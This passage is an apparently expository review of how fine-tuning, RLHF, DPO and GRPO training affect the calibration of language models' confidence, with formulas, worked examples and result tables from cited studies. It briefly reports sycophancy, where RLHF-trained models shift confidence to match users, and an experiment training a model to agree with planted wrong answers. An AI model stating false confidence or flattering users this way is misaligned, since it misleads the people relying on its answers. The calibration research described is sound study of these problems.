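*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that blamed miscalibration on the instruction data. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for three passes (epochs) over equal-sized samples from two datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and responses from 175 example tasks, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. The researchers measured the ECE of the fine-tuned model's token probabilities on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU.

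Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and in almost every run calibration got worse with more training. On MMLU, however, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the original after one epoch and got worse only later. This early improvement makes overfitting a better explanation for the overconfidence than the loss function itself. With LoRA, which trains only added weights, calibration barely deteriorated, with changes in ECE of around 0.001 as training continued.

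Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant because it is less diverse. In a plot of responses by meaning, Alpaca's form dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's are more evenly spread. But the two datasets also differ in authorship and style, and no experiment varied diversity alone. They also found that RLHF added no significant miscalibration after instruction tuning. This is only weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because the RLHF runs used LoRA, which had also limited the damage from instruction tuning.

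The choice of data also affects calibration in newer models. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on three instruction datasets with the same loss. Its ECE on MMLU was 0.113 after Alpaca, 0.050 after Tulu 3 and 0.038 after OpenHermes. For Gemma2-2B, though, the ECE was about 0.35 after all three, so the model matters too.

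Label smoothing, the remedy tested, lowers the target probability of each token in the demonstration from 100% to, say, 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the vocabulary. If the same token always follows a given context, the loss is then lowest when the model gives that token a probability of about 90%, so repeated training no longer pushes the model toward certainty. With label smoothing, LLaMA3-8B's ECE fell to 0.073, 0.012 and 0.016 on the three datasets, and Gemma2-2B's fell to 0.125, 0.020 and 0.016. Accuracy on MMLU changed by about one point at most.

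The smoothed loss is not a proper score. If a token appears 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of about 63%, so training with it encourages underconfidence. Smoothing improves the curve only when something else makes the model too extreme, and a diagonal curve may then result from two errors that cancel. Smoothing helped much less in LLaMA3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng prove that a narrow final layer combined with a large vocabulary limits how concentrated a model's predictions can be, which would leave less overconfidence to correct. Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this explanation well, since it is small, has a very large vocabulary and improved the most. They attribute its improvement to a cap on the raw scores behind its probabilities, but by their theorem a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

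### Questions the model could already answer

Even a diverse dataset may consist largely of things the model already knows. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a collection of science questions, and varied the share that Llama3-8B could already answer. As that share rose, calibration got worse on new OpenBookQA questions and on two other question sets. When the model trained only on familiar questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. When it trained only on unfamiliar ones, accuracy and confidence rose together.

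Wang and colleagues explain this by how quickly the model absorbs familiar material. There is also a simpler explanation, the selection effect of filtered benchmarks in reverse. The familiar questions are, by construction, ones the model gets right, so the log score correctly rewards nearly 100% confidence on them. But these questions are unrepresentative. If the model carries that confidence over to unfiltered questions and gets 75% of them right, it is overconfident by almost 25 points.

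Deleting familiar questions does not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them helped on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but hurt on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead keep all the data and penalize high confidence only on examples where the model's loss is already low. This reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning.

An analyst who has the tuning data can check for both problems by holding some demonstrations out of training and plotting the calibration curve for them. If the model's probabilities are too extreme even on these demonstrations, it has probably overfitted. If the curve is near the diagonal for them but not for the test questions, the demonstrations probably differ from the test in difficulty, subject or format.

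Fine-tuning can also change discrimination (how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones), which the curve doesn't show. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure. Discrimination got worse in 112 and better in 104, though the paper calls this a change in calibration. It also found that measures based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident, while those based on agreement between samples tended to become underconfident. The same training could therefore appear to have opposite effects, depending on which measure the analyst plots.

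### Too concentrated or too varied

Limited data can also leave a model too uncertain. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) study what they call the collision probability, the chance that two answers sampled independently for the same prompt match. If survey respondents split 70% to 30% between two options, their collision probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The model's answers are too concentrated if its collision probability is higher than the respondents', and too varied if it is lower.

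Let p be the people's probabilities, q the fitted model's, and b the average of q − p over many repeated training runs. The model's average collision probability then exceeds the people's by

Var(q) + ‖b‖² + 2p·b

where Var(q) adds up the variances of the model's probabilities across runs. The first two terms can't be negative, so they always push toward concentration. The third can have either sign, and is negative when the model underrates the common answers.

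In the survey example, suppose every run gives the common answer 60%. The variance is 0, the second term is 0.02 and the third is −0.08, so the collision probability is 0.52 and the answers are too varied. If half the runs instead give it 80% and half give it 40%, the average is still 60%, but the variance adds 0.08. The collision probability rises to 0.60, and the answers are slightly too concentrated. The loss does not inherently push the answers toward being too varied or too concentrated.

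Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. A divergence of 0.01, for instance, limits the gap to 0.1. The divergence is the avoidable part of the log loss, so a model whose loss on new data is close to the minimum can't be far too concentrated or far too varied.

To test this, they fine-tuned four chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. For three of the models, the median ratio of the model's collision probability to the people's started between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the ideal ratio of 1, but a little fine-tuning moved it further away, to as much as 2.2 on the US General Social Survey. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. A second test used human-written programs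 and measured how similar they were instead of counting exact matches. In that test, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't inherently sharpen a model's probabilities. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because a model that splits 30% to 70% where people split 70% to 30% matches people's collision probability even though its forecasts are wrong.

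Ordinary instruction data do seem to sharpen a model's output distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to sample from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. They repeated each request 200 times and measured how far the results were from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Olmo 2, the average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR.

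To isolate instruction tuning, they added different fractions of its weight changes to the base model and kept the prompt fixed. The distance rose with the fraction, reaching 0.317 with the full change and 0.410 with 125% of it. Further training on text without instructions did not increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruct version.

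Calibration to the demonstrations could explain why the two studies differ. The survey data contained many people's answers to the same question, so a model had to spread its probability across those answers to get the best log score. Instruction datasets mostly give one response per instruction and rarely ask for random draws, so a model trained on them learns to commit to an answer. This sharpening needn't extend to the probabilities a model states. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the target distribution instead of drawing from it, its average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03.

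Training stages after instruction tuning can also concentrate a model's probabilities, so the concentration doesn't show which stage caused it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, as Olmo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning.

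*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction tuning reduced the entropy of the first answer token in a family of Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints, and preference optimization then widened the top token's lead over its rivals. On factual questions, the ECE rose from 0.018 in the base version to 0.262 in the instruct version. Accuracy also fell by ten points, so greater confidence accounts for only part of the rise.

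### Supervised fine-tuning as a repair

Fine-tuning with the log score can also repair a distorted curve. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started three training runs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One used supervised fine-tuning, one used DPO, and one used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with the standard right-or-wrong reward. Each run lasted 1,600 steps and used the same 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks.

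For the four tasks with fixed options, the confidence is the probability of the chosen option. For the other three, the model wrote an answer and was then asked whether it was correct, and the confidence comes from comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
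| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Their table doesn't support this for calibration, because both runs lowered the ECE. Only DPO reduced the AUROC, and the drop was small. They acknowledge that the starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment can't show what GRPO or DPO would do to a well-calibrated model.

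They attribute the lower ECEs to higher accuracy. If a model is always close to 100% confident, each extra point of accuracy removes a point of calibration error. This explanation fits most of the tasks, but not trivia questions answered without supporting documents. On those questions, GRPO reduced the ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, and DPO reduced it to 0.172 while accuracy fell.

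Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to those trivia questions by confidence into ten equal groups. The starting model's curve was a step, with average confidence jumping from 23% in a group where 24% of answers were right to 98% in the next group, where 34% were right. After GRPO, the curve was still a step, but the jump came between groups where 44% and 67% of answers were right. A right-or-wrong reward should put the jump about there, because "Yes" is the better bet whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong.

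Supervised fine-tuning replaced the step with a gradual curve, though confidence was slightly too moderate at both ends. In the least confident group, average confidence was 12% and accuracy was 5%. In the most confident group, the figures were 94% and 98%. In log-odds, a line through these two points has a slope of about 1.4.

All three runs used the same questions, so the objective was nearly the only difference between them. The experiment is good evidence that the log score produces graded confidence, whereas a right-or-wrong reward leaves a step in the curve. The evidence on DPO is weaker because, for the written answers, the rejected response was an empty string, which teaches a model little about telling right answers from wrong ones.

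The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary instruction tuning. Its test questions came from the same seven tasks as its training data, and the training data had two features that most instruction datasets lack. It included the question "Is this answer correct?" with the right verdict, which trains the model's confidence directly to match correctness. Its worked solutions also came from the model's own correct outputs. When Xie and colleagues used the original solutions for the GSM8K mathematics problems instead, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

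### Overconfidence in the model's own answers

A chat model's training data use a format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, the role the model plays. The format itself has a modest effect on calibration. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison of six model pairs, adding it raised the tuned models' average ECE by only another 3 points. In *The Alignment Paradox*, three tuned models tested without the chat format still made 4 to 14 times as many errors at 95% confidence or above as their base versions.

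The format matters more when a model judges an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the four options for each MMLU question one at a time, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given the answer, or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways. Average confidence and ECE were both higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

| Confidence measure | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Extra ECE |
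|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 10 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 18 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 26 points |

On average, the effect went in the same direction for mathematics problems, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without options. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, where the extra confidence was 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

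Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it has generated. Another explanation is that the model is calibrated to the demonstrations. In instruction data, the assistant's turns are mostly correct, while users' messages contain guesses and mistakes, so a model that has learned these frequencies should be more confident in the assistant's turns. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations or show which stage of post-training is responsible. The wording also differed a little, at least for the stated percentage, where the prompt asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

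The remedy requires no retraining. Once the model has answered, the analyst puts the question and the answer in a new user message and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up on average to between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's.

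## What preference optimization does to the curve

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that calibration broke down at the DPO stage, where training stops using the log score. The theory behind RLHF and DPO suggests how the curve should bend there. The size of the bend depends on what the judges reward, which several teams have measured directly.

### How a reward stretches the log-odds

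If 51% of raters preferred one answer and 49% another, a model would maximize its reward by always giving the first, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Standard RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned checkpoint where this stage starts. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the reference, so the reward matters more when β is small.

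The best possible model under this objective has a known formula. It multiplies the reference's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, the rescaling cancels out:

log-odds(tuned) = log-odds(reference) + (reward of A − reward of B)/β

Suppose the reference is perfectly calibrated. Its log-odds for A, called L here, are then also the true log-odds that A is right. Suppose too that the difference in reward is κL + δ. The number κ measures how strongly the reward favours whatever the reference already favoured, and δ is a fixed bonus for A. The tuned model's log-odds are then (1 + κ/β)L + δ/β, and solving for L gives a calibration curve with

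slope a = 1/(1 + κ/β)

intercept b = −δ/(β + κ)

If κ and β are both 0.1 and δ is 0, the slope is 0.5. An answer with a 75% chance of being right has log-odds of 1.10, the reward adds 1.10 more, and the tuned model gives the answer a probability of 90%. If A always means "yes" and δ is also 0.1, the intercept is −0.5, and a "yes" with a probability of 90% is right only 65% of the time. Judges who like agreement could create such a bonus. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that RLHF can increase sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to match the user's beliefs.

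The optimum is a standard result, but this curve is only an illustration based on it, because real differences in reward may not follow a straight line and training may stop well short of the optimum. The formula describes how often the model gives each answer, so it applies to token-probability and sampled confidence but not to stated confidence.

Preference optimization adds log-odds from the reward to those of the reference model, which is also how Bayes' rule combines independent pieces of evidence. If the judges have information that the reference model lacks, and the reward gives it the right weight, the tuned model becomes more accurate and stays calibrated. The tuned model becomes overconfident when the reward repeats information the reference model already had. When κ equals β, it counts the same evidence exactly twice, which is the mistake that gave naive Bayes a slope of 1/2.

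Reward errors unrelated to correctness also flatten the curve. Suppose κ and δ are both 0, but the difference in reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by a β of 0.1 gives an error of 1 in the log-odds. If the true log-odds have a variance of 2 across questions, the slope falls to about 0.67, as in the earlier example of noisy reports. Halving β would lower it to 0.33. Asking the model again wouldn't average this error away, because training has built it into the model.

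The two causes affect discrimination differently. Stretching all the log-odds by the same factor leaves answers to two-option questions in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. Random errors in the reward shuffle the order and lower AUROC. An analyst who finds a low slope after preference optimization should therefore compare AUROC before and after the stage, ideally on questions where both checkpoints chose the same answers.

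### From a majority to near-certainty

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows what the formula does when raters disagree. Reward models usually assume that the log-odds of a rater preferring A to B equal the difference in their rewards. If 80% of raters prefer A, that difference is ln 4, or 1.39. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the tuned model's log-odds are 13.9, so it gives A 99.9999% of the time. Published values of β are typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

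Suppose the raters' shares were perfectly calibrated, so that an answer preferred by 80% of them was right 80% of the time. The tuned model's curve would then have a slope of β, in this case 0.1, and the model would be far too confident even though the raters were not. Only a β of 1 would reproduce the raters' shares.

In a 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to the reference model instead. If the reference model gives one of two answers a 99% probability, training with a reward model that scores both equally leaves it at 99%. In tests on pairs of responses, the reference Llama-2-7B model often gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Differences in length may explain this, since each added token lowers a response's probability.

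The reference model's influence is mostly good for calibration, though. When a calibrated reference model gives an answer 99%, it is right about 99% of the time, so the tuned model should keep that number. The paper proposes replacing the usual penalty with one that makes the model match the reward model's preferences. This makes sense for questions of taste, but on questions of fact it could replace a calibrated probability with the raters' opinion.

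Slocum and colleagues also changed the penalty and then measured calibration. The KL penalty keeps the model's responses close to the reference's and keeps them varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, controls variety with a separate coefficient, α. At the optimum, every log-odds is β/α times what DPO would produce. In the illustration above, where DPO doubles the log-odds, setting α to twice β would return the curve to the diagonal.

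They started from an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B model, trained it on a large preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU and TruthfulQA. They measured confidence as the normalized probability of the letters A to D. DPO made calibration worse. Raising α improved it, and the variants soon became better calibrated than the starting model, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

The starting checkpoint and preference data stayed the same and only the objective changed, so this is good evidence that the form of the penalty contributes to overconfidence. The variants were also better calibrated than the starting model, which suggests that instruction tuning had already left it somewhat overconfident. The calibration results cover only one model and two question sets, so they can't show how large the effect is in general.

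Instruction tuning also concentrates a model's answers, so it may contribute to such extremes. When Jang and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to choose evenly among several options, they chose the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some targets, the gap in log-odds between the top option and the others was above 14, about as large as the gap in Slocum and colleagues' 80% example.

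### Why judges favour what the model already finds likely

The illustration works only if κ is positive, meaning that judges reward responses partly for being likely under the reference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue from cognitive psychology that people like familiar, easy-to-process text, so raters favour conventional responses even when these are no better.

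To test this, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the response to which a base model assigned higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. It did more often than chance. A response's chance of having the higher rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater, depending on the base model, when the difference between its probability and the other response's was one standard deviation above average rather than one below.

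Their estimates of the bias were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. These can't be used directly as κ, because they measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, the first estimate is equivalent to a κ of only 0.0057, which gives a slope of 0.95 when β is 0.1. Using 0.57 itself would give a slope of 0.15. The two measures are the same for a one-token answer, but a preference for familiar prose may not apply equally to a choice between the letters A and B. The estimates are therefore better evidence for the sign of κ than for its size.

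The bias appears in more than one dataset. Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four sets of preference data, and the models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This test didn't hold correctness constant, so some of the agreement must reflect real quality. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more preference data doesn't remove the effect, because even a perfect estimate of what raters want includes their preference for typical responses.

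AI judges may add to the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that language models comparing responses favoured text from models in their own family. That text was also more predictable to the judge, with the average token about twice as probable. Adjusting for predictability cut the estimated favouritism by 61%. The paper leaves open whether predictability causes the preference. If it does, using a judge closely related to the model in training would reward that model for text it already assigns high probability.

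### Why stated confidence rises

Stated confidence is part of the response, so judges can reward it directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models do this. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one is known to be better, and attached a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). An instruction before each prompt explained the scale.

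The table gives results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO-trained model that can also serve as a reward model. The percentages come from counts of which response each model scored higher.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better response beats worse one, no confidence attached | 92% | 75% |
| Better response: high confidence beats low | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response: high confidence beats low | 87% | 59% |
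| Better response with low confidence beats worse one with high | 41% | 64% |

In the second and third rows, the two responses differed only in the stated confidence. A well-designed reward would favour high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. ArmoRM favoured high confidence on both, so strongly that a bad answer with high confidence usually scored higher than a good answer with low confidence. The DPO model had the same bias, but much weaker.

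Leng and colleagues also used common-sense questions to compare two released models with their earlier versions, from before preference optimization. The earlier versions stated a range of confidences, but after RLHF or DPO the stated confidences were mostly near the top of the scale. This matches the bias in the reward models, but it is only a before-and-after comparison.

Better evidence comes from changing the reward. Both of their remedies modify PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF:

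- **PPO-M** retrains the reward model on responses with random confidence scores attached, so that it learns to score high confidence above low on preferred responses and below it on rejected ones.
- **PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare response, and compares that score with a running average of recent ones. Stating high confidence then raises the reward of a response that is above average and lowers the reward of one that is below.

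In tests on six question sets with Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, both remedies gave a lower ECE than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On GSM8K, for example, PPO-M reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. Changing how the reward treats confidence changed the calibration, so the bias in the reward models is probably a cause of the overconfidence.

Neither remedy is a proper scoring rule, however. In PPO-C, the reward for a response with bare score r, running average m and stated confidence s (from 0 to 1) is

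r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

The formula is linear in s, so a model does best by stating 100% when it expects to score above average and 0% when it expects to score below. The linear score creates the same incentive, but based on being right rather than on scoring better than usual. If training pushed this incentive to its limit, the curve would become a step. PPO-M has a related weakness, because its training data distinguish high confidence from low but give no reason to prefer 80% to 90%. A fall in ECE after either remedy is welcome, but an analyst should check the histogram to see whether the model still states intermediate confidences.

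Reward models also respond to confidence in words, though they don't always score the strongest wording highest. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) scored expressions of certainty with a reward model from OpenAssistant. Plain answers scored 4.0 on average, answers with an emphatic phrase 0.8, and answers with a hedge −1.9. People in the study relied on the plain answers 86% of the time, the emphatic ones 89% and the hedged ones 10%. Training a model on these rewards would therefore discourage "I think" without encouraging "I'm certain".

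Rewarding a model for confident words doesn't necessarily change its token probabilities. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers, with an extra reward for words that express certainty. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE of its token probabilities rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance. This is weak evidence of a collapse, though Sahoo reads it as the start of one. It also doesn't rule out a larger effect from stronger training, because the model often resisted the planted answers and trained for only 750 steps. The experiment didn't measure the model's stated confidence, which the extra reward would most likely affect.

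*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless found that the confidences stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were typically better calibrated than their token probabilities. This is compatible with Leng and colleagues' results, because they compared stated confidence before and after preference optimization, while Tian and colleagues compared two kinds of confidence after it. Preference optimization can inflate both kinds but inflate token probabilities more.

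### When one temperature repairs the curve

The best-known evidence on token probabilities is OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the post-trained one was not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits this comparison as the first observation of the problem. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the miscalibration came from RLHF. The nine recent model reports discussed earlier omit calibration, so the nearest substitute is outsiders' tests of open checkpoints, such as those of Olmo 2.

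An earlier experiment is more informative about the shape of the distortion. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues tested a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It looked very miscalibrated, but dividing its raw scores by a single number, a temperature of 2.5, largely fixed the problem on several tasks. They presented this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature couldn't undo.

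Dividing raw scores by 2.5 divides every log-odds by 2.5. If that puts the curve on the diagonal, the original curve had a slope of about 0.4 and an intercept near 0. In the illustration's terms, κ was about 1.5 times β, and δ was small. Slocum and colleagues' example would produce a slope of 0.1, so this model was much less distorted than the formula's more extreme cases.

The success of one temperature suggests that training stretched the log-odds by a common factor and left the underlying information intact. Random errors in the reward are a less likely explanation, because their effect depends on how much the true log-odds vary across questions. If the errors add a variance of 1 to the log-odds, a question set whose true log-odds have a variance of 2 needs a temperature of about 1.5, while one with a variance of 8 needs only about 1.1, so a single temperature would not calibrate both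 sets well.

A good fit from a single temperature shows the form of the distortion, but not which training stage caused it. Preference optimization may be the cause, but overfitting can also make log-odds too large by a roughly constant factor. Desai and Durrett's models were trained without preference data, and they also needed smaller log-odds on new Quora questions.

For some other models, adjusting a single temperature has not been enough. Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested three DPO-trained models on a mixture of MMLU, medical and science questions. They compared a single temperature with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 similar questions with their correct answers.

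| Model | ECE after DPO | With one temperature | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

A single temperature removed more than half of the error for Olmo 2 and Mistral but less than half for the Llama model. The remaining error can't come from a uniform stretch, but it may come from one that differs between kinds of question. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning, predicting a separate temperature for each token because the damage from RLHF varies. It reports calibration 10% to 50% better than earlier methods.

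Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model trained on pairs of responses gives the chosen response a larger share of the pair's probability than the share of people who prefer it. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, right or wrong. Their results fit this explanation but don't rule out others, because the fine-tuning that corrected the overconfidence both removed the collapse and taught the models the subject and the question format.

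They also call poor calibration after alignment a universal issue, but they can't show this with the models they chose. They selected models that were notably badly calibrated, and passed over Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. A curve near the diagonal therefore doesn't prove that a model skipped preference optimization.

Their theory divides models into two regimes. The threshold between them is the accuracy of the most accurate model that could still be perfectly calibrated. Models below the threshold can be calibrated without losing accuracy, while those above it supposedly can't avoid some calibration error. They place most preference-tuned models below the threshold. This fits the table, where the fine-tuning lowered the ECE and raised accuracy by two to four points. When they also trained the models to predict the text of the questions,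 accuracy on similar questions rose to between 83% and 85%, but the ECE stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. They interpret this as crossing into the second regime.

The threshold is hard to defend as a general limit. A model that is right 83% of the time could assign 83% confidence to every answer it chooses, which would bring the ECE to zero without changing any answers. Its confidence would no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones, but the definition of the regimes requires only accuracy and calibration. The second regime is therefore better read as a description of where their fine-tuning ended up. On science questions from a dataset not used in training, the extra training made no consistent difference to accuracy, and the models' ECE was higher than after the simpler fine-tuning in all three cases. This looks more like overfitting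 than a limit on what calibration can achieve.

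## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers does to the curve

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces raters with an automatic check, so raters' tastes can't explain any overconfidence that follows. One possible cause is the right-or-wrong reward, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on its leading answer. Another is a step in GRPO, the dominant training algorithm, that can push probabilities to the extremes even when the reward is a proper score. Both can leave a model that assigns near-certainty to its answers whether or not they are right, but they have different remedies.

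### From guessing to certainty

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of about 67%.) Under the 3-point penalty, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.20. Ordinary grading has a threshold of 0, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know".

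Researchers can also use thresholds to measure calibration without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. If a model answers a question at a threshold of 75% but declines at 90%, its confidence is presumably between the two, and it should be right on 75% to 90% of such questions.

Guessing doesn't bend the calibration curve by itself. A model that gives its guesses a 5% probability and gets 5% of them right is still on the diagonal. The bend comes from what the reward does to the probabilities. Suppose a model can't tell a group of two-option questions apart, and answer A is right on 60% of them. If the model gives A a probability of π, the average training step changes the log-odds of A in proportion to

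0.2 × π(1 − π) under the right-or-wrong reward

0.6 − π under the log score

When π is 90%, the log score pushes the log-odds down with a force of 0.30, and it keeps pushing them down until π reaches 60%. The right-or-wrong reward still pushes them up, with a force of 0.018. This upward push weakens as π approaches 100% but never reverses, so how extreme the model becomes depends partly on how long it trains. With the KL penalty described earlier and β at 0.1, π would settle at about 92%, but Damani and colleagues, among others, train without that penalty.

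If the model can learn the right answer to each training question, its certainty on those questions is justified. It becomes overconfident when it carries the same certainty over to new questions, as can happen after fine-tuning on questions it can already answer.

### Confidence near 100%, before and after

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) followed this process in Qwen3-8B, training it with GRPO on mathematics problems and testing it on the 2024 AIME with eight sampled responses per problem. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They define confidence as the product of a response's token probabilities, but a long response could hardly score as high as 0.88 on that measure, so the figure probably covers only the final answer or averages over tokens.

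The run is clear evidence that confidence bunched near certainty, but weaker evidence that calibration got worse, because accuracy also rose. The figures in the table are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
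| Stated, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

The ECE fell for both kinds of confidence, as it did in Xie and colleagues' GRPO run. Ma and colleagues therefore rely on a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their formula implies that it can't be larger than the ECE, but the reported value is larger, so they probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. If so, these answers became more overconfident, but there may have been fewer of them. The fall in AUROC is easier to interpret. It means that after training, confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right.

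Training with a right-or-wrong reward can push a model's stated confidence to a single value. Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards its accuracy was 63.0%, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence after every answer would get the same results. The ECE was higher before training, at 0.53, because accuracy was only 39.7%. On six other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Part of that rise may come from the prompt, since Damani and colleagues asked the base and trained models for their confidence in different ways.

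A reward for correct answers favours certainty about the answer, but not any particular wording. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every mixture of correct responses earns the maximum reward, so a model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" does as well as one that always writes "Paris". Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that, unless training rewards variety, any best solution puts all the probability on a single correct response, but Dymetman's result shows that this claim is too strong.

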